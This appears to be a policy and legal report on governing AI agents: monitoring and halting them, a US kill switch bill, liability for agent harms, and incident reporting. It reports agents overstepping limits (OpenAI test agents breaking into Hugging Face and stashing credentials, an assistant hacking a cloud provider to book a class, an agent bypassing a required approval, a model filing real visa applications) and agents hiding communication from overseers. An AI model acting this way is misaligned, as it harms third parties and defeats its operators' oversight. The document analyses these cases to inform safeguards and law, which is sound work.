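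Better approval requests can also help. IMDA recommends keeping them short, stating the risk, and requiring a written justification for the most dangerous actions. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, adds a plain-language explanation to complex commands, so a user who can't read a command still knows, for example, that it copies a database without changing it. But if the model writes the explanation, a hijacked model could write a false one. IMDA therefore also wants reviewers who know the subject well enough to judge the action itself. People who use an agent because they can't write software themselves may not be able to do this.

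### Watching agents and stopping them

*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses the Hugging Face break-in and how to anticipate similar incidents. Painter, METR's president, told senators at the 30 September hearing that agents act so fast and in such volume that humans often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). The reviewer calculation supports him, at least for companies with many agents, though a small firm with two agents could still check everything they do.

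The damage an agent does before someone stops it depends on its speed and on how long an alert takes to reach a person who can act. At one action a minute, a ten-minute delay lets one agent take ten more actions. If 1,000 agents share the same fault, they take 10,000. For serious alerts, IMDA suggests halting the agent automatically until a person reviews the case. Less urgent alerts can wait for a scheduled review.

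A monitor that automatically halts agents would interrupt legitimate work once a minute if it wrongly halted 0.1% of the company's 60,000 hourly actions. Halting an agent halfway through a task can also do harm, for instance if it has closed a customer's old account but not yet opened the new one. If the monitor is built on the same model as the agent, the same planted text may mislead both, so the monitor shouldn't be the only check.

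A warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* describes a letter to OpenAI in which Senator Josh Hawley complained that the company had learned of its agents' "rogue behavior" and let them continue for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Hawley is right that OpenAI had enough warning to stop the runs. An organisation can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which alerts require a stop and letting the person on call order one without a manager's agreement.

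Stopping the model may not stop everything it has started. An agent may have scheduled a payment, launched sub-agents or saved credentials elsewhere. OpenAI's agents, for example, saved credentials on an outside account. So the company running the agent also has to cancel pending jobs and revoke its tokens.

When an agent is shut down, someone has to do its work. IMDA warns that employees may forget how to perform critical tasks by hand once agents have taken them over. The company may then hesitate to switch off an agent even when it has good reason to, so its ability to shut the agent down depends partly on regular practice without it.

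### Reversal and earned autonomy

Reviewing actions afterwards doesn't delay the agent, and it finds common errors efficiently. If reviewers check a random 1% of actions and the agent has made the same mistake 300 times, the probability that they see it at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But if the agent has made a single catastrophic mistake, the probability that they see it is 1%.

Finding a mistake only helps if someone can undo it. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back an email that a stranger has read. It can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If its bank holds each payment for an hour, a reviewer has that hour to notice a wrong one and cancel it.

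Organizations can also give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, did this with two coding agents in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use the agents, only for low-risk systems, and the agents could not connect to MCP servers. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a way to reach approved servers from an isolated environment. In the second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published its update, GovTech planned to add developers in other agencies and then outside contractors.

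A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. If an agent makes serious errors independently at a rate p, the probability of seeing none in n actions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 payments without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean payments. The 1,000 agents would make that many in half an hour, but checking the payments at 30 seconds each would take 250 hours.

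The calculation also assumes that future work will resemble past work. An agent's record of processing 30,000 legitimate invoices reveals little about how it will handle a malicious one. Changing the agent's underlying model also makes that record less reliable as a guide, and IMDA suggests that such an update may call for a full governance review.

### The kill switch bill

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require shutdown controls on the most powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

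The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would initially cover companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used computing worth more than $100 million to develop it. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop running the model, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities or returning to an earlier version.

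Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term includes interference with a lawful shutdown, hiding actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It also includes a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, DHS could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could also go to court. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day.

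The test is what the developer or operator intended, so a hijacked agent could count, although NIST's definition of a control incident excludes it. Including hijacked agents makes sense for an emergency power, because officials may have to stop an agent before anyone knows why it acted.

However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power. DHS might reply that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*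 (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the bill addresses the problems this incident caused. To do so reliably, it would have to cover tests that affect outsiders.

A shutdown order might also come too late. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. The Hugging Face case supports him, because DHS could not have sent an order to the right company before OpenAI knew the agents were its own. The requirement that companies keep a working shutdown ability would probably prevent more harm than the power to order a shutdown.

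Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to exceed it. Any minimum standard carries this risk, and he offers no evidence that companies now compete on their ability to shut models down. OpenAI's slow response in June and July suggests that a minimum could be an improvement.

The bill's definition of a loss of control is a bigger problem. One of its examples is a system that changes safety restrictions without authorisation. The hypothetical uptime agent that disabled security updates would arguably qualify, even if it had harmed nobody, and DHS would then gain emergency authority over the model it ran on. Only the requirement of proportionate action would prevent an excessive order. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), published in Lawfare, argues that proposals for kill switches leave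 dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill specifies who would decide, but it is vague about when action would be justified.

An excessive order could hurt many people who have done nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for every customer, Tom's Hardware reports. Access returned on 1 July. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses losing access to a model that they depend on and the bill covers. The milder measures would help if companies had built them beforehand, since a developer that can suspend one account doesn't have to cut off everyone. A business could also keep a tested backup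 model from another developer.

An order to a developer cannot switch off copies of a model that other people run. This limits the bill's value against stolen or published weights, although DHS would have to consider how companies release weights when it updates the rules on coverage. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can still shut it down there without waiting for the developer or the government.

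## Who is legally liable for what an agent does?

Stopping an agent does not compensate anyone it has already harmed. Victims can sue only a person or company behind the agent, because the law does not treat an AI system as a person.

A small claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot how the airline's discount for bereaved travellers worked, and it told him he could pay full price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to honour this. It argued before the tribunal that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words, according to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay.

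The law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) predicts that American courts will agree. They probably will on similar facts, but that case was simple because Moffatt was the airline's customer and the chatbot had misdescribed the airline's own fares. An agent built with parts from several companies can also harm a stranger by a method nobody chose.

### An assistant that breaks in to book a class

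IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a May discussion paper from a working group of more than 20 people in Singapore's legal community, applies civil law to such a case. In its example, Alice uses a personal assistant sold by Company Y, which built it on another company's model. Y's terms warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and make users responsible for what it does. Alice keeps her contact and card details in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z. She tells the agent to ask her before any high-impact action.

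Alice tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get her details. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it classed the break-in as high-impact and would normally have asked Alice first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

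Something similar happened in Australia. On 10 August 2026 ABC News reported that an assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), it also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. That customer's loss was too small to justify a lawsuit. If most harm by agents is this small, victims will seldom sue, whatever the law allows. Z and its customers, however, have lost enough to make a claim worthwhile.

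### Agency and contract

The law firm Dickinson Wright explains that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, a computer program is only an instrument of the person using it. An AI agent is therefore not a legal agent in the way that an estate agent acting for a seller is. The firm thinks this hurts companies, because they cannot claim that the AI agent acted on its own.

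But the rule also helps them. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. No equivalent rule covers tools. If one of Y's employees had broken into Z's servers to finish a task for Alice, Z might have needed to show only that the employee was doing Y's work. Because a program did it, Z has to show that a person or company was at fault or that the product was defective.

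A company that supplies AI can be an agent in the legal sense. Dickinson Wright cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant accused Workday, a vendor of AI hiring software, of discrimination. A federal court in California allowed the claim to go ahead, reasoning that the vendor could be liable as the employer's agent.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law as a guide for writing new rules. According to Mondaq's summary of his Notre Dame Law Review article, AI agents raise the problems that agency law developed to handle: an agent has information its principal lacks, exercises discretion, and may have divided loyalties. Kolt argues that the traditional remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties work badly on software. He wants affected people to have a say in how agents are designed, agents' decisions to be open to audit, and the law to allocate liability clearly. An audit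 would help Z find out what happened, but these principles do not by themselves settle whether Alice, Y or the model's developer should pay.

Contract law is clearer about the booking itself. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a contract formed by an "electronic agent" can bind its user even if no human reviewed it. So if the assistant had booked a year of classes instead of a single class, Alice might have had to pay.

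Whether she could cancel for mistake is harder. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a glitch at a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange tried to reverse the trades, which required showing that the other side knew of the mistake. The majority looked at what the program's author knew when he wrote it, and let the trades stand. A dissenting judge asked instead whether any reasonable trader would have recognised a gross error. The majority's test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but an AI agent may make choices that its programmer never considered. The dissenter's test fits agents better, but makes it harder to predict which deals a court will uphold.

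Contracts generally bind only the people who made them. The strangers whose data leaked have no contract with Alice or Y, so they cannot enforce Y's terms. Z may be better placed if Alice holds an account with it, because its terms probably prohibit intrusions by her or her software, and breach of contract does not usually require proof of carelessness. Z's easiest claim might therefore be against Alice, even though she did more than anyone else to prevent the break-in and is probably the least able to pay damages.

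### Negligence

The strangers would rely mainly on negligence. They would have to prove that a defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable type of loss. The table applies this test to each likely defendant, including an employer in case Alice was using the assistant at work.

| Defendant | What it arguably failed to do | Its likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
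| Model developer | Train the model to keep to its instructions and refuse illegal acts, or disclose how often it does not | It could not anticipate every use of a general model |
| Company Y | Test the agent for dangerous shortcuts and build in an approval step | It took the usual precautions and warned its users |
| Employer | Restrict the agent's access and monitor it | Booking a class is a low-risk task |
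| Alice | Watch what the agent was doing | She told it to ask first, and an ordinary user cannot watch an agent all night |

A claim against the company that supplied the browser tool would be weaker, since the tool correctly carried out the commands it received. If Z's own security was poor, a court could reduce Z's compensation and let Z's customers claim against Z.

A duty of care requires a fairly close relationship between the parties. Y has never dealt with Z's customers, and IMDA notes that a duty to them could amount to a duty to the whole world. Many US courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. A court could reject the claim on either ground before examining Y's safeguards.

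If a court did examine them, it would have to decide how much care was enough. American judges sometimes use a formula proposed by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < ΔP × L

B is the cost of the precaution, ΔP is the reduction in the probability of an accident, and L is the loss if one happens. Suppose an approval step that the model cannot bypass would cost Y $50,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $4 million break-in from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is $80,000 a year, so Y should have built it. If the step cost $100,000 a year, Y could leave it out without being negligent, and the victims would bear the loss. For agents, nobody knows these probabilities accurately, so the two sides would argue mainly about industry practice.

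Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle to liability than it seems, because a defendant generally needs to have been able to foresee only the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. A company that runs a trading agent can foresee financial losses, even if it never imagined the agent would cause them by stealing from other people's accounts. Some members of the Singapore group still thought a break-in was too big a leap from booking a class to be foreseeable. Others replied that everyone knows agents act unpredictably. One described a real agent that needed an engineering manager's approval to release a software fix. The manager was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval.

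The group wrote before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. A developer that released a capable agent today would find it much harder to argue that hacking was unforeseeable.

Proving causation is likely to be the most expensive part of the case. The break-in might have resulted from the model's training, Y's software or Alice's instructions, and the companies Z would be suing hold the evidence about the first two. The agent's written reasoning helps Alice because it suggests that a better-worded instruction would have made no difference, but such reasoning does not always accurately explain why a model acted. Some of the group therefore suggested requiring companies to keep records, or having courts presume certain facts unless the company disproves them.

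The analysis changes somewhat if the agent obeyed text that an attacker planted. The attacker would plainly be liable, but victims may never identify him. Y could argue that the attacker's deliberate act was the real cause. That argument is weaker if Y should have guarded against such an attack, and Y could hardly deny that it should have, because prompt injection is now so well known.

In California, Y could not defend itself by arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars that defense for any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI system. Y could still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault, and Z would still have to prove its case. The statute is therefore narrower than Mondaq's reading, which is that a company cannot argue it lacked control over the agent's decisions. AB 316 blocks the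 Air Canada argument, which had already failed, and the law probably matters most as a warning to companies that were counting on that argument.

### Defective products

Under product liability, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. It is not yet clear whether an AI agent counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company go forward, but that was an early ruling in one case. Singapore's product liability laws do not cover losses from AI. In many US states, a claimant who challenges a product's design has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, so the parties still have much of the same argument about whether the maker took reasonable care.

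The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers defective AI systems placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The directive also does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party, such as a hacker, contributes to the harm.

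Even so, the directive would do little for the victims in this scenario if they lived in Europe. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes Z. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data, such as deleted family photographs. They cannot claim for purely financial losses or for a breach of privacy alone, so the victims of identity theft would probably need to rely on another law.

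### Why hacking law fits badly

A person who broke into Z's servers would be committing a crime. In the United States the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which also lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000. Its central offences require that the defendant intentionally or knowingly accessed a computer without authorisation. That requirement is hard to apply here, because Alice intended to book a class and Y intended to sell an assistant.

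Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations. If a user orders an agent to hack, the user's intent is clear and the agent is just a tool. If the user gives a vague order to an agent known to be good at hacking, a court might ask whether the break-in was so foreseeable that the user knowingly took part in it. If neither the developer nor the user could have anticipated the break-in, as with Alice, intent is very hard to prove.

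A company can't always escape liability by avoiding the facts, because under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat people as knowing what they deliberately avoided confirming. This could apply to a company that suspected its agents of breaking into other systems and chose not to look at their logs. Ignored warnings or disabled safeguards would also count against a company, and OpenAI had both before the Hugging Face break-in. But an organisation that misunderstands a warning is not wilfully blind, even if it handled the warning badly.

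Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a clause about recklessness as a more promising route. They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some outside connection could be reckless. However, the clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then "recklessly causes damage", so the access must be intentional even though the damage need only be reckless.

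The precedents they cite have the same limit. In *United States v. Morris*, the court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program damaged computers on a network without further direction from him. He had written it to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had told its agents to use only one specified flaw. In *Bowen v. Porsche*, a carmaker intentionally sent a remote update that allegedly damaged a vehicle's system, though it did not mean to cause damage.

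Victims have fared better in civil cases about agents when the company behind the agent knew it was unwelcome. Amazon sued Perplexity because its Comet browser kept entering customers' password-protected accounts after Amazon had withdrawn permission. Although the customers had agreed to the access, a court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted an injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Unlike Perplexity, which knew that Amazon objected, Y did not know that its agent was inside Z's servers.

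Two lawsuits against OpenAI may clarify the law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's computer access and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the claim, citing the technical report it published and a model it held back. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly over how safe the company makes its products appear. Consumer protection claims of this kind do not require proof that anyone intended to hack, so they may be easier to win. They also do less for a victim such as Z, because they are mainly meant to change the company's conduct.

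### Bills before Congress

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the CFAA to cases like these. As MeriTalk describes it, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to build in reasonable safeguards if it knew or had reason to know the agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop either. Murphy says company heads could face prison, and Hawley had earlier said the bill would raise criminal penalties, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

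In the class scenario, Alice would probably not be liable. She knowingly ran the agent, but running it with an instruction to ask first was not reckless. Y would face a greater risk of liability, because "reason to know" depends on what a sensible company would have realised. Most developers of capable agents would meet that test after the disclosures of 2026, so the case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

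This standard is close to negligence. It works well for compensation but is harsh as a basis for imprisonment, since criminal law seldom jails people for what they merely should have known. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a Washington event in October also warned against presuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. Congress could meet the objection by keeping "reason to know" for civil claims and requiring actual knowledge or recklessness for crimes.

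The bill had not become law by late November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) called it unlikely to advance before then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers for the next Congress. But President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation and could veto a bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

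Other proposals would make civil claims easier. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Durbin, would classify AI systems as products (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*), which would settle the question *Garcia* left open. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Z and its customers are such third parties.

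Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is mainly about consumers. Warner published a draft in June and introduced the bill on 21 July, and it is now before the Senate Commerce Committee. Large platforms would have to let users delegate their access to registered AI agents. According to a summary of the draft quoted in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, agents with sensitive access would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", meaning they must put the user's interests first. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove those that broke the rules.

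The bill would require agents to follow their users' instructions, so Y's assistant would arguably have breached it by not asking Alice. But the bill mainly creates duties to users, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) point out that it does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than the user expected, the user, the hotel, the booking site and the agent's provider could all dispute who should pay.

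### Should a company pay when nobody was careless?

The agent might have broken in even though Y and the model's developer both took reasonable care. Under negligence law, Z and its customers would then bear their own losses. Strict liability would make a company pay without proof of fault. English law has imposed it since the 1868 ruling in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a case in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine.

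Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would bring strict liability. He also proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, to give developers a reason to prevent disasters too large for any company to pay for. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He told senators that hacking laws can be hard to apply because Congress wrote their intent requirements for humans, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

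Some of the Singapore group objected that strict liability treats a company that tested its agent thoroughly the same as one that did not. It does after any one accident, but the careful company would expect to pay less over time. In the earlier example, Y would expect to pay $120,000 a year for break-ins without the approval step (3% of $4 million) and $40,000 with it. The $80,000 difference would give Y a reason to take care without a court having to decide what care was reasonable. A similar objection about users is more persuasive, because Alice would have less reason to tell her agent to ask first if she never had to pay.

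The group's other concern was that the liability could be almost unlimited. An agent can do far more damage than a defective kettle that burns down a house, because it can pass through several companies' systems and harm thousands of people at each. Firms might stay out of useful markets as a result. Legislators could cap the damages, limit strict liability to high-risk uses, or end it after one or two steps from company to company, so that Y might owe damages to Z but not to everyone whose data Z had stored.

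Critics of new liability in the United States often point to China. At the hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed that America must stay competitive in AI. RedState predicts a "chilling effect" and compares the Hawley-Murphy bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison is reasonable when a criminal directs the agent, since a developer cannot prevent every misuse. It does not fit Alice's case, where the agent acted on its own and no criminal was directing it. The concern about competition is also reasonable, though a law covering harm in the United States would apply, at least in principle, to Chinese developers that sell there.

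The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law and voluntary commitments. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Alston & Bird note that the order does not expand the act. The order should help against deliberate attackers, but it does not solve the intent problem. In September, technology executives signed a White House commitment describing each company as responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could stop being "morally bound", Krishnan reports.

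The argument for waiting is reasonable. Most of the Singapore group thought the common law could handle many of these disputes, and Ohm praised its flexibility, though he also wants Congress to act. But the common law develops only when someone can afford to bring a case, as a large cloud provider probably can but the gym's customer cannot.

A strict liability claim is also worth little against a company with no money. One answer is compulsory insurance, perhaps modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. That law requires each operator to buy private insurance up to a set amount, makes all operators contribute if an accident costs more, and caps total liability. The panellists in Washington pointed out that AI risk is hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share a weakness.

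Shared weaknesses are a serious problem for an insurer. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. On average it will pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the yearly total will usually be within about $60 million of that. If every company uses the same model and one flaw affects them all, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion in a single year. Compulsory insurance would therefore probably need a cap or a government guarantee, and either would leave victims or taxpayers with some of the cost.

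### How suppliers pass the loss to customers

Companies are already allocating these losses by contract. Dickinson Wright describes updated commercial terms from one of the largest AI developers that make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Y's terms treat Alice in much the same way. If each company in the chain disclaims responsibility to the next, the loss ends up with the last one to sign, which often had the least say in how the agent works.

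A disclaimer does not stop Z from suing the model's developer, because Z never agreed to it. The disclaimer could still help the developer argue that it owed no duty or had given adequate warning. The developer's contract with Y may also contain an indemnity, a promise by Y to repay whatever the developer has to pay others. If a court ordered the developer to pay Z $4 million, the developer could try to recover that sum from Y. If Y is a small company, repaying it could mean bankruptcy over a fault in a model Y had no power to inspect.

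Larger customers can negotiate their contracts, and Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) advises them to define which actions an agent may take and to state that any action beyond those limits is a breach by the supplier. They can also ask for spending caps, logs and the ability to undo actions. A company whose purchasing agent works unsupervised all week might insist on a right to cancel any purchase within seven days, though sellers would probably charge more for this or refuse.

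Consumers rarely have that choice. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act limits some disclaimers, and many other countries have similar laws, but the Singapore group was unsure how far these laws would protect an agent's user. It also doubted that people learn enough from a general warning that agents may act unexpectedly. Alice could not have learned from Y's warning that booking a class might involve a burglary, and she could have been sure of avoiding the risk only by booking the class herself.

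## What do governments require, and how do they learn of incidents?

Z's customers can sue only if they learn that an agent broke in and whose agent it was. Governments need the same facts, and in 2026 they mostly got them from companies that announced incidents, victims who noticed them, or outside researchers who found traces of them. Governments have tried to learn more through advice, a voluntary pledge, a demand that companies report incidents, and laws. The advice covers many more kinds of incident than the laws do, but nobody has to follow it.

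### Advice from the security agencies

The guide to AI agents by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is joint advice from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies sort the risks into five types:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than its task needs, like the purchasing agent that could change contracts.
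- Design and configuration: engineers set up the surrounding system badly, for instance by checking permissions only at startup.
- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, deceives people, or obeys someone it should not.
- Structure: connected agents pass errors to one another. In the agencies' example, a small flaw makes agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources and some of them accept invented results as true.
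- Accountability: people cannot establish why a system acted or who should answer for it.

The types overlap. In an example that the agencies classify under behaviour, a malicious employee without administrator rights asks a patching agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, regardless of who asks. Tighter permissions would prevent this, so the example could equally illustrate privilege.

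The agencies' main advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but they acknowledge in their introduction that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. An organisation that followed the advice literally would have to withdraw those agents. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before giving it to an agent, which is less ambitious but easier to follow.

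On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for developers. These are also voluntary, but more specific, and they cover five stages of an incident. OpenAI's experience before and after the Hugging Face break-in shows what each practice might have changed.

| Stage | Some of the recommendations | What happened at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | Use disposable machines, and let agents communicate only through intended channels | Agents left messages for one another in a shared software store |
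| Detect | Monitor agents' reasoning and outputs, and set decoys to catch those that escape | A team saw the agents' notes in May, but leaders did not understand what they meant |
| Respond | Stop the affected agents, pause similar ones, and have people and another family of models check the facts | A run continued after the alert of 27 June, and outside investigators later relied on a model that had taken part |
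| Recover | Check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it | Tests resumed on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day |
| Report | Tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised, and share timelines and transcripts | OpenAI recognised its own agents nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began |

The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar objects that the practices are not addressed to the victims, since none of them was training or testing an agent when it was hit. Developers that follow the practices would still help victims, because they should notify even third parties whose systems an agent used on the way to its final target, according to the summary in the National Law Review. But developers can only notify victims of incidents they have noticed.

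### Can existing cybersecurity frameworks hold AI security?

The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. The October practices allow a rough test of whether this works, because the agencies marked where each recommendation draws on an existing standard. The first practice, on technical controls, has ten parts. Eight cite a control in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and a ninth cites NIST's handbook on incident response. The remaining part, which advises giving agents clear instructions about the scope and limits of their task, cites neither. So for preventing incidents, the existing frameworks seem to contain most of what a developer needs.

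A company normally recovers from an attack by restoring a clean copy of the affected system. This may not work for an AI agent that misbehaved during training, because the training itself may have taught it the behaviour. If the developer restores an earlier copy and resumes the same training, the model may learn the behaviour again. Penalising the behaviour could also teach the model to hide it. The October practices therefore include "training-safe recovery", which has no real equivalent in conventional incident response. It should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

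Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) argues that frameworks such as NIST's handbook do not adequately cover systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. A company that cannot tell how far a problem extends may suspend far more than it needs to. According to MeriTalk, NIST's report on its May workshop similarly warns that response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. NIST's plan to revise its handbook suggests that the agencies are right about where AI security belongs, but that the frameworks still need new material on agents.

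### A pledge, a demand and an offer

The White House accord of 29 September is a stronger commitment than advice because Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

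On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January. The controls should keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, a clear response to the summer's break-ins. None of the announced milestones involves telling the government about an incident, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a milestone.

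The administration separately asked developers to report incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, and when that failed to load it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had just created, then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

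The Force's demand has no obvious legal basis. No general federal law requires an AI developer to report an agent's uninstructed actions, and the bills that would require this have not passed. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October without discussing new laws or rules. It gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's leaders, is designing the reporting system.

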